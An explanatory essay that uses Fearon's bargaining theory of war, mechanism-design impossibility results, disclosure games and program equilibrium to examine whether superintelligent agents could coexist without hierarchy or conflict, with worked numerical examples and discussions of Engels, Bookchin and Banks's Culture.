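# Could a civilization with superintelligence live without hierarchy or conflict?

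## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

A superintelligence is an artificial system, or a population of such systems, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some writers expect that a civilization of superintelligent agents would have neither wars nor rulers. On this view, fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, so agents clever enough to see this would reach a deal instead. People put up with rulers largely because big groups of equals coordinate badly, so agents that coordinate well would not need rulers. The hope goes back to nineteenth-century socialism and has long appeared in science fiction, and some people who write about advanced AI now hold a version of it.

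The claim has two parts, that a civilization with superintelligence could live without hierarchy and that it could live without conflict, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other. An empire that disarms its provinces ends war among them, but it does so through hierarchy. A loose community with no commander may have nobody who can stop a fight once it starts. A person could accept that superintelligent agents would live in peace and still expect someone to be in charge.

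In ordinary speech "conflict" covers both quarrels and wars, which makes the first claim sound less plausible than it is. A disagreement is a difference of aims or beliefs. A costly conflict is an outcome, such as a war or a carried-out threat, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. Two agents that want the same star for different projects disagree, but they are in costly conflict only if they wreck the star or each other when they could have shared it or tossed a coin for it. By this definition, no costly conflict takes place when a weak agent hands over everything it has because resistance is hopeless, so a civilization could avoid costly conflict and still be very unjust.

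"Hierarchy" is just as loose a term. It can mean a hierarchy of command, a lasting arrangement in which some members can give others orders and enforce them, as in an army. It can mean unequal power, where some members could take or impose more than others, whether or not anyone gives orders. A landowner with a private militia has more power than neighbors without one, even in years when the militia stays in barracks. It can also mean status rank, an ordering by esteem or influence without power to enforce, like the standing of a mathematician whom everyone consults.

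The claim is plainly false if it means that nobody would ever disagree. Agents with different aims will disagree, and even agents with the same aims will differ about the facts if they have seen different evidence. The claim is nearly as implausible if it means perfect equality of power, since a system with ten times the hardware of another can do things the other can't. Other readings make the claim true but trivial. A single superintelligence alone on its planet has nobody to fight or obey, and the claim is true by definition if an agent doesn't count as "sufficiently intelligent" until it stops fighting.

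The remaining questions are whether several superintelligent agents with different aims would reliably avoid damaging conflict, and whether they could do so without a standing hierarchy of command. The second raises a harder question about how unequal power in a community can become before it matters little that nobody gives orders.

Supporters envision four routes to such a community. The first is better bargaining, in which agents would predict the outcome of a fight well enough, and commit to a deal firmly enough, to agree on a division without fighting. The second is merging, in which several agents would replace themselves with one that pursues a combination of their goals. The third is abundance, which would remove the motive for conflict because few agents fight over what they all have in plenty. The fourth is convergence of values, which would remove disagreement if enough thought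 leads every mind to the same view of what is worth wanting.

### Administration in place of government

Older versions of this hope relied on shared ends and on abundance produced by factories. In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels describes the state as an instrument that one class uses to hold down another, and he argues that classes exist because production is too low. When a society's labour yields barely more than it needs to survive, nearly everyone toils, and a small group that escapes the toil takes charge of law, science and public business, then uses its position to exploit the rest. In his view, once production is high enough and under common ownership, no class remains to hold down. Then "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things", and the state dies out without anyone abolishing it.

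Friedrich Engels credited the idea to Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social reformer of the generation before him. But Saint-Simon's own plan had a hierarchy. It included a new form of Christianity that Engels called "rigidly hierarchic", and it put bankers in charge of all production through their control of credit.

The media historian Ben Kafka, in *The Administration of Things*, traces the famous phrase not to Saint-Simon but to his disciple Auguste Comte, who wrote in the 1820s that the government of things would replace that of men. Comte meant that scientists would discover laws of society, and that these would replace anyone's arbitrary will, whether a king's or an assembly's. He left the work to experts. Engels took "things" to mean the objects that a society has to manage, and he tacitly assumed that the workers would know how to manage them. Neither man said much about what happens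 when two honest administrators want to use the same railway for different purposes.

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin identified the missing premise in a 1958 lecture that Kafka quotes. Where people agree on ends, Berlin said, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. He meant this as a criticism of people who hoped to do away with politics, but someone who believes that values will converge could use it unchanged as a prediction.

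Two other reactions in Kafka's history are relevant to separating the two claims. The French sociologist Raymond Aron concluded from the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century that whoever wants to administer every object must control every individual, so administration brings back command under another name. Joseph Stalin, reporting to his party in 1939, argued that Engels's formula assumed socialism had won everywhere. He said a country with enemies on its borders needed an army, punitive organs and an intelligence service, and therefore a state. Stalin had obvious reasons to like that conclusion, but it is still true that a community that must be ready for war with outsiders has a strong reason to keep a chain of command at home.

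The American anarchist Murray Bookchin, in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), kept the economic half of Engels's argument but rejected the transitional state. He argued that scarcity had supplied the historic rationale for private property, class domination, the patriarchal family and the state, and that this rationale no longer held because machines that make other machines had brought enough for everyone within reach. But he thought it absurd to equate a post-scarcity society with a large quantity of goods, because domination also persists in habits and in what people expect of one another, and he complained that hierarchy had survived inside socialist parties and planned economies. The book's title essay adds that the same technology that could free people also gives the state better weapons, detection and propaganda. Bookchin, one of the best-known advocates of the abundance route, therefore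 treated abundance only as a precondition, a weaker position than his admirers sometimes attribute to him.

### Dath ilan and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A newer version of the hope depends on skill at bargaining. Dath ilan is an invented world in fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and his co-authors. Its people find war more puzzling than wicked, because they cannot see how intelligent parties could fail to notice that both would do better by signing an enforceable treaty and dividing what the war would have consumed.

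On the internet forum LessWrong, one reader of the stories applied this idea to the real future, predicting that agents with fundamentally opposed moral outlooks will stop fighting once their intelligence passes a threshold not far above the human average, without any side having to conquer the others first. The reader contrasted this with *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri*, a 1999 strategy game in which human factions fight harder as they approach superintelligence, because whoever gets there first has the most say over what the new mind will value. A dath ilani would consider that last war a blunder, because the gains from superintelligence would be so large that every faction could get more of what it wants by agreeing beforehand on how to divide them.

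Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument exact. An agent's expected utility from an action is the sum of the values it places on the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that A and B both claim a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A's expected utility from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If they split the territory 60 to 40 without a war, each is better off by 10.

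A change like this, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off, is a Pareto improvement. The 60–40 split is one of a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, called the bargaining range. The dath ilani are right that war in the example is a waste for both sides.

The example assumes that both sides will keep the deal. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model in game theory, shows what can happen when they can't ensure this. A and B each decide whether to disarm or to arm, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's utility and the second is B's.

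| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. A does better by arming in either case, and the same holds for B, so both arm and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual disarmament would be a Pareto improvement, at 3 each, but it is not an equilibrium because either side could then get 5 by arming.

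Even two flawless reasoners will both arm if they care only about these payoffs, play once and cannot bind themselves. They can avoid this only if the game changes, through repeated play, some link between their choices, or a promise that neither can break. The key word in the dath ilani proposal is therefore "enforceable". A commenter on the LessWrong post asked what enforcement mechanism could survive the arrival of superintelligence, and intelligence alone does not provide one.

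The traditional way to prevent conflict is to have a ruler, and the physicist Max Tegmark gives a general version of this argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), a survey of possible futures with AI. A large group can gain from cooperation and still lose everything to cheaters, so it may be in every member's interest to hand some power to a higher level that can punish them. Citizens do this with governments, and the cells of a body do something similar with an immune system that kills cells that stop cooperating. The arrangement lasts only if neither level would gain by abandoning it. A government that gives its citizens too little in return for obedience gives them a reason to overthrow it.

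Tegmark reads history as a trend towards coordination over ever larger distances, and he extends this reasoning to space under the heading of "cosmic hierarchies". Competing nations and corporations now occupy the top level, but he thinks technology has advanced far enough that a world with a single power at the top would probably be stable too. He does not insist on one outcome, and his dozen scenarios include both an "egalitarian utopia" and a "benevolent dictator". Still, his argument is a serious obstacle to the claim that a civilization could be free of both hierarchy and conflict, because in his account hierarchy keeps the peace. To live without either, superintelligent agents would need a way of keeping promises that does not require someone on top.

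Shared norms are one possible basis for such a civilization. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that norms may already exist that rest on the preferences or agreements of what he calls a "cosmic host", and that humans may have both moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that conforms to them. A newcomer that conformed would be following norms that others had settled. Whether that amounts to life without hierarchy depends on how the host settled them.

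### The Culture as a test case

The fullest picture of a civilization with superintelligence that tries to live without hierarchy or conflict is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, which a friend posted to an internet newsgroup in August 1994, Banks describes a society of some thirty trillion people, human and machine, spread across the galaxy. It has no real money and no laws. Minds, artificial intelligences far more capable than humans, look after its ships and most of its large orbiting habitats.

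Banks based his case for anarchy more on geography than on intelligence. On a planet, a state can surround a rebellious town and starve it out. A ship or habitat in deep space is harder to subdue because it must be nearly self-sufficient, it can often move away, and an attacker who breaches the hull destroys what it hoped to control. Banks concluded that beyond a certain level of technology a degree of anarchy is arguably inevitable. He admitted that the old powers could prevent this at the moment of break-up, when they still have their instruments of repression, but he simply assumed that the chance to escape would recur until somebody took it.

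By the definitions above, the Culture has little hierarchy of command. Anyone may propose a referendum on anything, and everyone affected by the result, human or machine, has one vote. People with bad manners face sarcastic articles and get fewer party invitations. But someone does enforce stronger measures in some cases, even if nobody holds an office for doing so. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the offender for life to prevent a second killing. The few AIs that turn out badly must choose between redesign, a smaller role and a restricted exile.

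Minds hold far more power than humans. Banks described the humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because the ship does not need them. The largest ships have at least the capacities of a large state. When citizens vote, a Mind or some lesser machine usually carries out the result, and if a Mind refused, its passengers could do nothing about it. Banks promised only that even arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds where the citizens live.

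The Minds look much more like equals among themselves. Banks explained that each of the largest ships holds everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do, so none of them depends on another for survival. The Culture is best understood as two societies in one place, a near-anarchy of Minds and a guardianship over humans. The guardianship is benign because Banks gave the Minds benign values. In the Culture, AIs design new AIs to enjoy existence and to want to understand the universe, and Banks took it for granted that any self-respecting AI would find it mad and boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. Because he wrote this convergence of values into the fiction, the Culture can't show that real systems would turn out this way. It does show how much the Culture's good behaviour depends on what its Minds happen to want.

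The Culture does not escape war either. It fought a long one against the Idirans, a rival civilization, after its ships and habitats had voted separately on whether to fight. The side that lost the vote called itself the Peace faction, declared itself neutral and left. Many of its members never came back, because the majority would not renounce the future use of force. The gravest disagreement in the Culture's history ended in separation rather than civil war, which was possible because people lived in homes that could move.

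## If fighting is wasteful, why would rational agents fight?

The bargaining argument for peace has sound theoretical support. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, two sides in a dispute always have some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. He treated this result as a puzzle, because wars happen anyway. Many accounts of war explain why fighting might tempt one side, but few explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off. His own explanations exclude leaders who reason badly and leaders who let others suffer the harm of their wars. They are therefore a good test of whether superintelligence would prevent war, because greater intelligence could cure bad reasoning and still leave the causes he identified in place.

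### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. Let x be A's share in a settlement, so B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. Whoever wins, the war reduces A's utility by cA and B's by cB. A's expected utility from war is then p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers the settlement when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, when x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war. The width of this range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever fighting costs anything, however uneven the balance of power.

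Fearon illustrates this with two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it. If they fight instead, each pays 20 dollars and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than a fight would.

The proof needs three assumptions. Both sides must know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not like gambling for its own sake, so they must value a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of winning all of it. And the stakes must be divisible enough for some split to fall inside the range.

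Fearon's two main explanations for war are compatible with this. The first is private information, which one side has about its own strength or resolve and the other lacks. If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 dollars can give both that much. Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so this disagreement has to come from something one of them is hiding. Each side would gain from a shared estimate, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

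The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone would prefer to fighting fails because someone would later gain by breaking it. This can happen when surprise attacks give an advantage. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the 100-dollar dispute wins with probability 0.8. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 dollars, so each person needs at least 60 dollars to keep the peace, but there are only 100 to share. Both would prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. Commitment problems also arise when one side expects to grow stronger and can't promise to keep today's terms.

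Fearon discussed a third possibility, that some stakes can't be divided, but doubted that it mattered much in practice. States can usually add side payments or take turns, and Mafia bosses have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid wars between their families. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell went further and argued that indivisible stakes are just another commitment problem.

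Suppose that A and B both claim a shrine that only one of them can hold. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a tenth of the shrine's value. War is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both should prefer it. But the loser of the draw gets nothing and would do better by fighting, since war is still worth 0.54 to A or 0.36 to B. The lottery therefore prevents war only if the loser is bound by the result. Powell pointed out that the lottery would also suit agents that enjoy risk, since it offers them the gamble without the damage.

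### An offer worth the risk of war

Private information can lead to war even when both sides calculate perfectly. In a simple example, two sides are dividing a pie worth 1, and a war would destroy a tenth of it and give the winner the rest. A proposer makes one offer, and a responder either accepts it or fights. Only the responder knows whether it is strong, with a 0.8 probability of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 probability. A strong responder expects 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from war, so it rejects any lower offer. A weak one expects 0.36 and accepts that.

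The proposer can't tell which type it faces. It can offer 0.72, which both types accept, and keep 0.28 for certain. Or it can offer 0.36, which a weak responder accepts, leaving the proposer 0.64. A strong responder fights instead, which leaves the proposer an expected 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If q is the probability that the responder is strong, the low offer is worth 0.64 × (1 − q) + 0.18 × q, which is more than 0.28 whenever q is below about 0.78.

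So a proposer that thinks there is a 50 percent chance the responder is strong will make the low offer, which has an expected value of 0.41 to the proposer, and half the time the two will go to war. The proposer took a good gamble and the strong responder refused a bad deal, so neither made a mistake. A more intelligent proposer with the same information would make the same offer.

Asking the responder how strong it is doesn't help, because a weak responder would also claim to be strong to get 0.72. Fearon found this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had a reason to issue the warning whether or not it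 meant to fight, so the warning did little to change German minds. Mobilizing an army is more convincing, but it also makes war more likely, which is why a bluffing state would hesitate to do it.

### Would better bargaining rules help?

An ultimatum is a crude way to bargain, and superintelligent agents could presumably invent something better, but a famous result in economics limits how much better it could be. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller who owns an object and a potential buyer, each of whom knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. It proves that, if the possible values overlap and are spread continuously over their ranges, no voluntary procedure can produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidizes the deal.

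In the simplest case, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. If a sale took place whenever v was greater than c, the average gain from trade would be 1/6, counting meetings without a sale as zero. The question is how much of this gain the procedure must give both parties to keep them honest.

A buyer who reports the value v would get the object with probability v, since that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount d could also report v, pay the same price on average and gain an extra v × d. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must let the buyer's profit rise at least that fast as the buyer's value rises. If a buyer with value 0 makes no profit, a buyer with value v must therefore make v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives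 the seller an average of 1/6. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, explains that each side must receive the entire gain from trade to be honest. Together they must receive 1/3 on average, but the trade creates only 1/6, so a subsidy must supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One such procedure has each party name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. If the seller values the object at 0.50 and the buyer values it at 0.60, then in equilibrium the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade even though a sale would have helped both. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail this way, but these are the sales that would have gained the traders the least, so only about 16 percent of the possible gains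 are lost.

The theorem would still hold for more intelligent traders, because its proof already assumes that both traders reason perfectly. They would be better at exaggerating, but just as much better at allowing for each other's exaggeration. The proof also covers every possible set of rules, including rules that nobody has thought of yet. Under any rules, a mediator could ask the traders for their true values and play the strategies they would have used. The traders could therefore reach any equilibrium result by reporting honestly to a suitable mediator, so it is enough to prove the theorem for honest reports.

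Agents could still avoid this problem by changing the conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. As the number of buyers and sellers grows, the loss per trader shrinks towards zero. The problem would also disappear if each side could see what the other wants.

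War also differs from a sale because both sides know that some peaceful settlement is always better than a costly war, whereas a sale shouldn't happen if the seller values the object more than the buyer does. Fey and Ramsay therefore derived the same kind of result for war itself in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), again covering every set of bargaining rules. They found that whether the two sides can always avoid war depends on what they are hiding from each other.

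If two sides hide only how much a war would cost them, some procedures guarantee peace. For example, when both know that the odds are even, a mediator can propose an even split. Each side then gets half, which is better than war, because war would give it half on average, minus the cost of fighting, whatever that cost is. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that dividing in proportion to military strength works the same way for any odds that both sides know.

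Hidden strength is a harder problem, as the strong and weak responders from the worked offer show. A procedure that guarantees peace must give the strong type at least 0.72. The weak type can imitate the strong one, so it must also get at least 0.72, which leaves the proposer at most 0.28. But if the two types are equally likely, the proposer expects 0.36 from war, so it will refuse the procedure. With these numbers, no procedure can guarantee peace unless the chance of facing the strong type is at least about 0.72. If that chance is between 0.72 and 0.78, a peaceful procedure exists, but a proposer that can make an ultimatum would still rather make a low offer and risk war.

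This problem is worse when war destroys little. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) shows that if fighting destroys little enough, any contract between two agents who are unsure of each other's strength must leave some chance of conflict. In an example where each type of agent is equally likely, peace can be guaranteed only if war would destroy at least a sixth of what the agents are fighting over. Superintelligent agents that could seize one another's computers without damaging them might therefore fight more often than agents that could fight only with nuclear weapons. The result is mildly reassuring about how much they would lose, since the guarantee of peace fails only when a war would destroy little.

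### Can the strong prove their strength?

Superintelligent agents might avoid this problem by showing each other what they have. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that being able to prove private information can be enough to make people reveal it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that anyone who conceals evidence should expect others to assume the worst, and so gains nothing by concealing it.

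Suppose that military strength runs from 1 to 10 and that any agent can prove its level without giving anything up. An agent at level 10 will do so, because otherwise its rivals would think it weaker. Rivals can then infer that any silent agent is at level 9 or below, which gives an agent at level 9 a reason to prove its level too. The same reasoning repeats down the scale until rivals can infer that any silent agent is at level 1. Economists call this unravelling. In the worked example, a strong responder would invite inspectors and receive 0.72, a responder that refused inspection would receive 0.36, and there would be no war.

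The argument is good but fragile, even in that example. A strong responder already expects 0.72 from war. If the proposer offers exactly 0.72 for proof of strength, it keeps all the savings from peace, and the responder has no reason to accept even a small loss from inspection. The proposer could promise 0.75 for proof, but after seeing the proof it would have an incentive to offer only 0.72.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes this condition exact for companies deciding whether to publish what they know. It proves that full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if disclosing never leaves a manager worse off, after costs, than letting the market assume the worst. Unravelling can also fail when nobody knows how much evidence the other side has, because a party with no evidence can't prove that it has none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common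 theme of earlier work. An agent that has built a powerful weapon but never fired it may be silent because it has no evidence to show. Weak agents can then stay silent too, and others can't be sure what their silence means.

It is also unclear how an advanced AI system would prove its strength. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between humans and AI with broadly human abilities. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such conflicts because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AI systems might read each other much better than humans can read either of them. But Jesse Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even then, learning how willing a complex civilization is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations,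 and that it might be hard to check that the civilization had supplied the right version of itself to simulate.

The hardest problem to solve is that some secrets lose their value when revealed. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of this gap to what only the Japanese knew. They had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, a plan of attack that used it, and a clearer idea of how much their own army had improved. If the Russians had believed all this, they might have offered better terms. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its troops, and Japan would have hurt its chances of winning by revealing its plan.

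A software flaw that an enemy doesn't know it has works the same way, because the enemy can repair the flaw once it learns of it. Inspections can also reveal more than they are meant to. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't attack on a guess, because it might choose the wrong place. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also learn where the weak point was, so the strong country refuses to let them in. If the rival thought from the start that a strong army was unlikely, it makes a low offer and the two go to war. Agents could avoid such a war if they could disclose information under binding conditions on how it is used.

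### Fighting the war on a computer

In the LessWrong discussion of dath ilan, one commenter proposed a way to deal with secret weapons. Alice and Bob would reveal all their capabilities to a trusted third party called Simon, who would simulate the war. Before the simulation, they would sign a treaty specifying who would pay what for each possible result. If Bob had a secret weapon, Alice would learn about it from the simulation, but by then she would already have agreed to pay according to the result. The commenter argued that both sides should always accept, since the treaty would give them the same results as the war without the deaths and damage.

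Another commenter tested the idea with a small game. With probability 0.5, Bob has a software exploit that would help him in a war against Alice, and only he knows whether he has it. He can attack, surrender or offer to let Simon arbitrate. If Bob offers arbitration, Alice can accept, attack, or audit her systems to remove any exploit and then attack. A war transfers 20 units of payoff from the loser to the winner and destroys another 10 of the loser's and 2 of the winner's. The audit reduces Alice's payoff by 3. She always wins a war unless Bob has an exploit that she hasn't removed, in which case the odds are even.

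| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| War, Bob has no exploit | +18 | −30 |
| War, Bob has an exploit (average) | −6 | −6 |
| Alice audits her systems, then attacks | +15 | −30 |
| Bob surrenders | +20 | −20 |
| Arbitration, Bob has no exploit | +20 | −20 |
| Arbitration, Bob has an exploit (average) | 0 | 0 |

It is not an equilibrium for Bob to always offer arbitration and Alice to always accept. If Bob always offers, accepting gets Alice 20 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 10. If she instead audits her systems and attacks, she gets 15 whether or not Bob had an exploit. So she would reject the offer, and Bob, expecting this, would not always make it.

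The commenter's software found 17 equilibria, and war breaks out at least some of the time in each. Fourteen are not very believable because they depend on Alice being ready to reject a surrender worth 20 to her and fight a war worth at most 18. In the other three, Bob attacks immediately if he has an exploit and surrenders if he doesn't, so war breaks out half the time.

The arbitration fails because Simon values the exploit by what it would do in a surprise attack, but Bob's offer gives Alice time to find it. If Bob has an exploit, he would pay at most 6 to avoid an immediate war. Once Alice receives his offer, she can get 15 by auditing and attacking, so no payment satisfies both. This result depends on the numbers. If the audit cost Alice more than 8, for example, she would do better to accept arbitration. The game therefore refutes the claim that rational agents would always agree to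 simulated wars, but it doesn't show that simulated wars would never work.

Both players would gain if Alice could bind herself in advance to accept Simon's verdict. Alice would average 10 instead of the 7 she gets in the three believable equilibria, and Bob would average −10 instead of −13. Secrecy creates the problem in this game, but a binding promise would solve it without anyone revealing a secret beforehand.

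Some wars don't fit the standard models of private information, in which a better understanding of an opponent leads to a deal. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although each side usually has an accurate idea of what the other can do after a few years of fighting. He also points to Britain in the late 1930s, which at first made concessions to Hitler because it was unsure how much he wanted, but became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of his aims.

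## Could superintelligent agents make binding promises?

Powell traced wars like these to shifts in power. Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger.

Suppose two sides must divide a pie worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A war today would settle who gets both pies and destroy a tenth of each. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.9, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.3. War today is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 to the declining side and 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18 to the rising side.

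If the two sides keep the peace today, the declining side can get at most the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising side could expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from a war, so it will accept no less, and that leaves at most 0.37 for the declining side. The declining side attacks today because it expects more from war than the 1.37 that peace could give it at most.

A binding promise would have helped both sides. If the declining side got all of today's pie and 0.70 of tomorrow's, it would have 1.70 and the rising side would have 0.30. Both would do better than in a war, as they would under any deal worth between 1.62 and 1.82 to the declining side. The rising side would gladly sign such a deal today, but both sides can see that tomorrow it would have to accept 0.30 when it could fight for 0.63.

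Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the sides have to divide minus what each could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is 2 − 1.62 − 0.18 = 0.20, while what the rising side can secure by fighting grows by 0.45. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, peace could give it 1.64, more than the 1.62 it could secure by fighting, so it would have no reason to attack. Powell showed that the same condition explains wars over surprise attacks and over concessions that would change the balance of power.

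Rapid progress in AI could produce large and sudden shifts in power. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives three reasons: more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems can help to improve AI. It applies these reasons to conflict between AI and humans, but they also hold between two AI systems if one finds an improvement first. It adds that a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself is hard to settle by compromise, because allowing a little self-improvement means allowing a small shift in power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a state that had the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that fear of such a rival could lead some leaders to take preventive action.

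Several political scientists doubt that today's states would go to war over advanced AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, and think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival's. Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AI with broadly human abilities will not end nuclear states' vulnerability to one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction, which may keep them from starting a war over it.

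The nuclear argument fits Powell's model well. If war in the example destroyed half of each pie instead of a tenth, fighting would be worth only 0.90 to the declining side, which could get more than that from today's pie alone. The argument from disbelief is less reassuring about superintelligent agents, because they would presumably foresee a shift in power. In this respect, greater intelligence could make war more likely.

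### Programs that read each other

Software agents may be able to make promises that states can't. A government can change its mind after signing a treaty, and nobody can inspect its intentions. A program's future behaviour depends on its code, which another program can read.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built a theory on this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses whether to arm or disarm. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

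In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both disarm and 1 if both arm. Suppose each player submits a program that disarms if the other program is an exact copy of itself and arms otherwise. The programs match, so both players disarm and get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program arms, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual disarmament is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and have no ruler to punish cheating.

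The weakness of this program is that it arms against every program except an exact copy of itself, even one that differs only by a single space and behaves identically. Two civilizations that had never met would be unlikely to write exactly the same code.

### Cooperation on proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), studied programs that base their choice on what the other program will do, not on how its code is written. One such program searches every proof up to some maximum length in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It disarms if it finds a proof that the other program will disarm against it, and arms otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it disarms only when the other side will too.

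It is harder to see what the program does when it meets its own copy. Each copy will disarm only if it finds a proof that the other will disarm, which depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first. One might expect this circle never to get started and both copies to arm. But if the maximum length is large enough, both disarm. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and the argument goes like this:

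1. Let C be the statement that the program disarms against its copy.
2. If C has a proof within the maximum length, the program will find it and disarm, which makes C true. The formal system can prove this conditional statement from the program's code, without knowing whether the search will succeed.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C.
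4. So a proof of C exists, and each copy finds it and disarms.

Löb's theorem is surprising because it seems to turn an "if" into a fact. If a system can prove "If C is provable, then C is true," then it can prove C. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then C is true." Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove what L asserts. It can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results it can prove C, so C is true by the theorem's premise. This shows that if L is provable, then C is true, which is exactly what L asserts. The reasoning is therefore a proof of L, and C follows.

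A real program can't search for proofs forever, so it needs a version of the theorem that tracks their length. Andrew Critch supplied one in 2019, under some assumptions about how efficiently a formal system can check its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaced these assumptions with theorems about a specific system and verified the result with the proof-checking software Lean.

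They also worked out what happens when this program, which arms unless it can prove that the other will disarm, meets its mirror image, which disarms unless it can prove that the other will arm. Swapping "arm" and "disarm" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. The first program cannot be exploited, so it arms and the more trusting one disarms. An agent that trusts others by default can therefore be exploited even if it can read their code.

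### Which promises could agents keep?

Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Suppose two players can each make a commitment that depends on the other's. Then any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself whatever the other did. An outcome is feasible if the players could bring it about by some combination of actions, or by a random draw between combinations.

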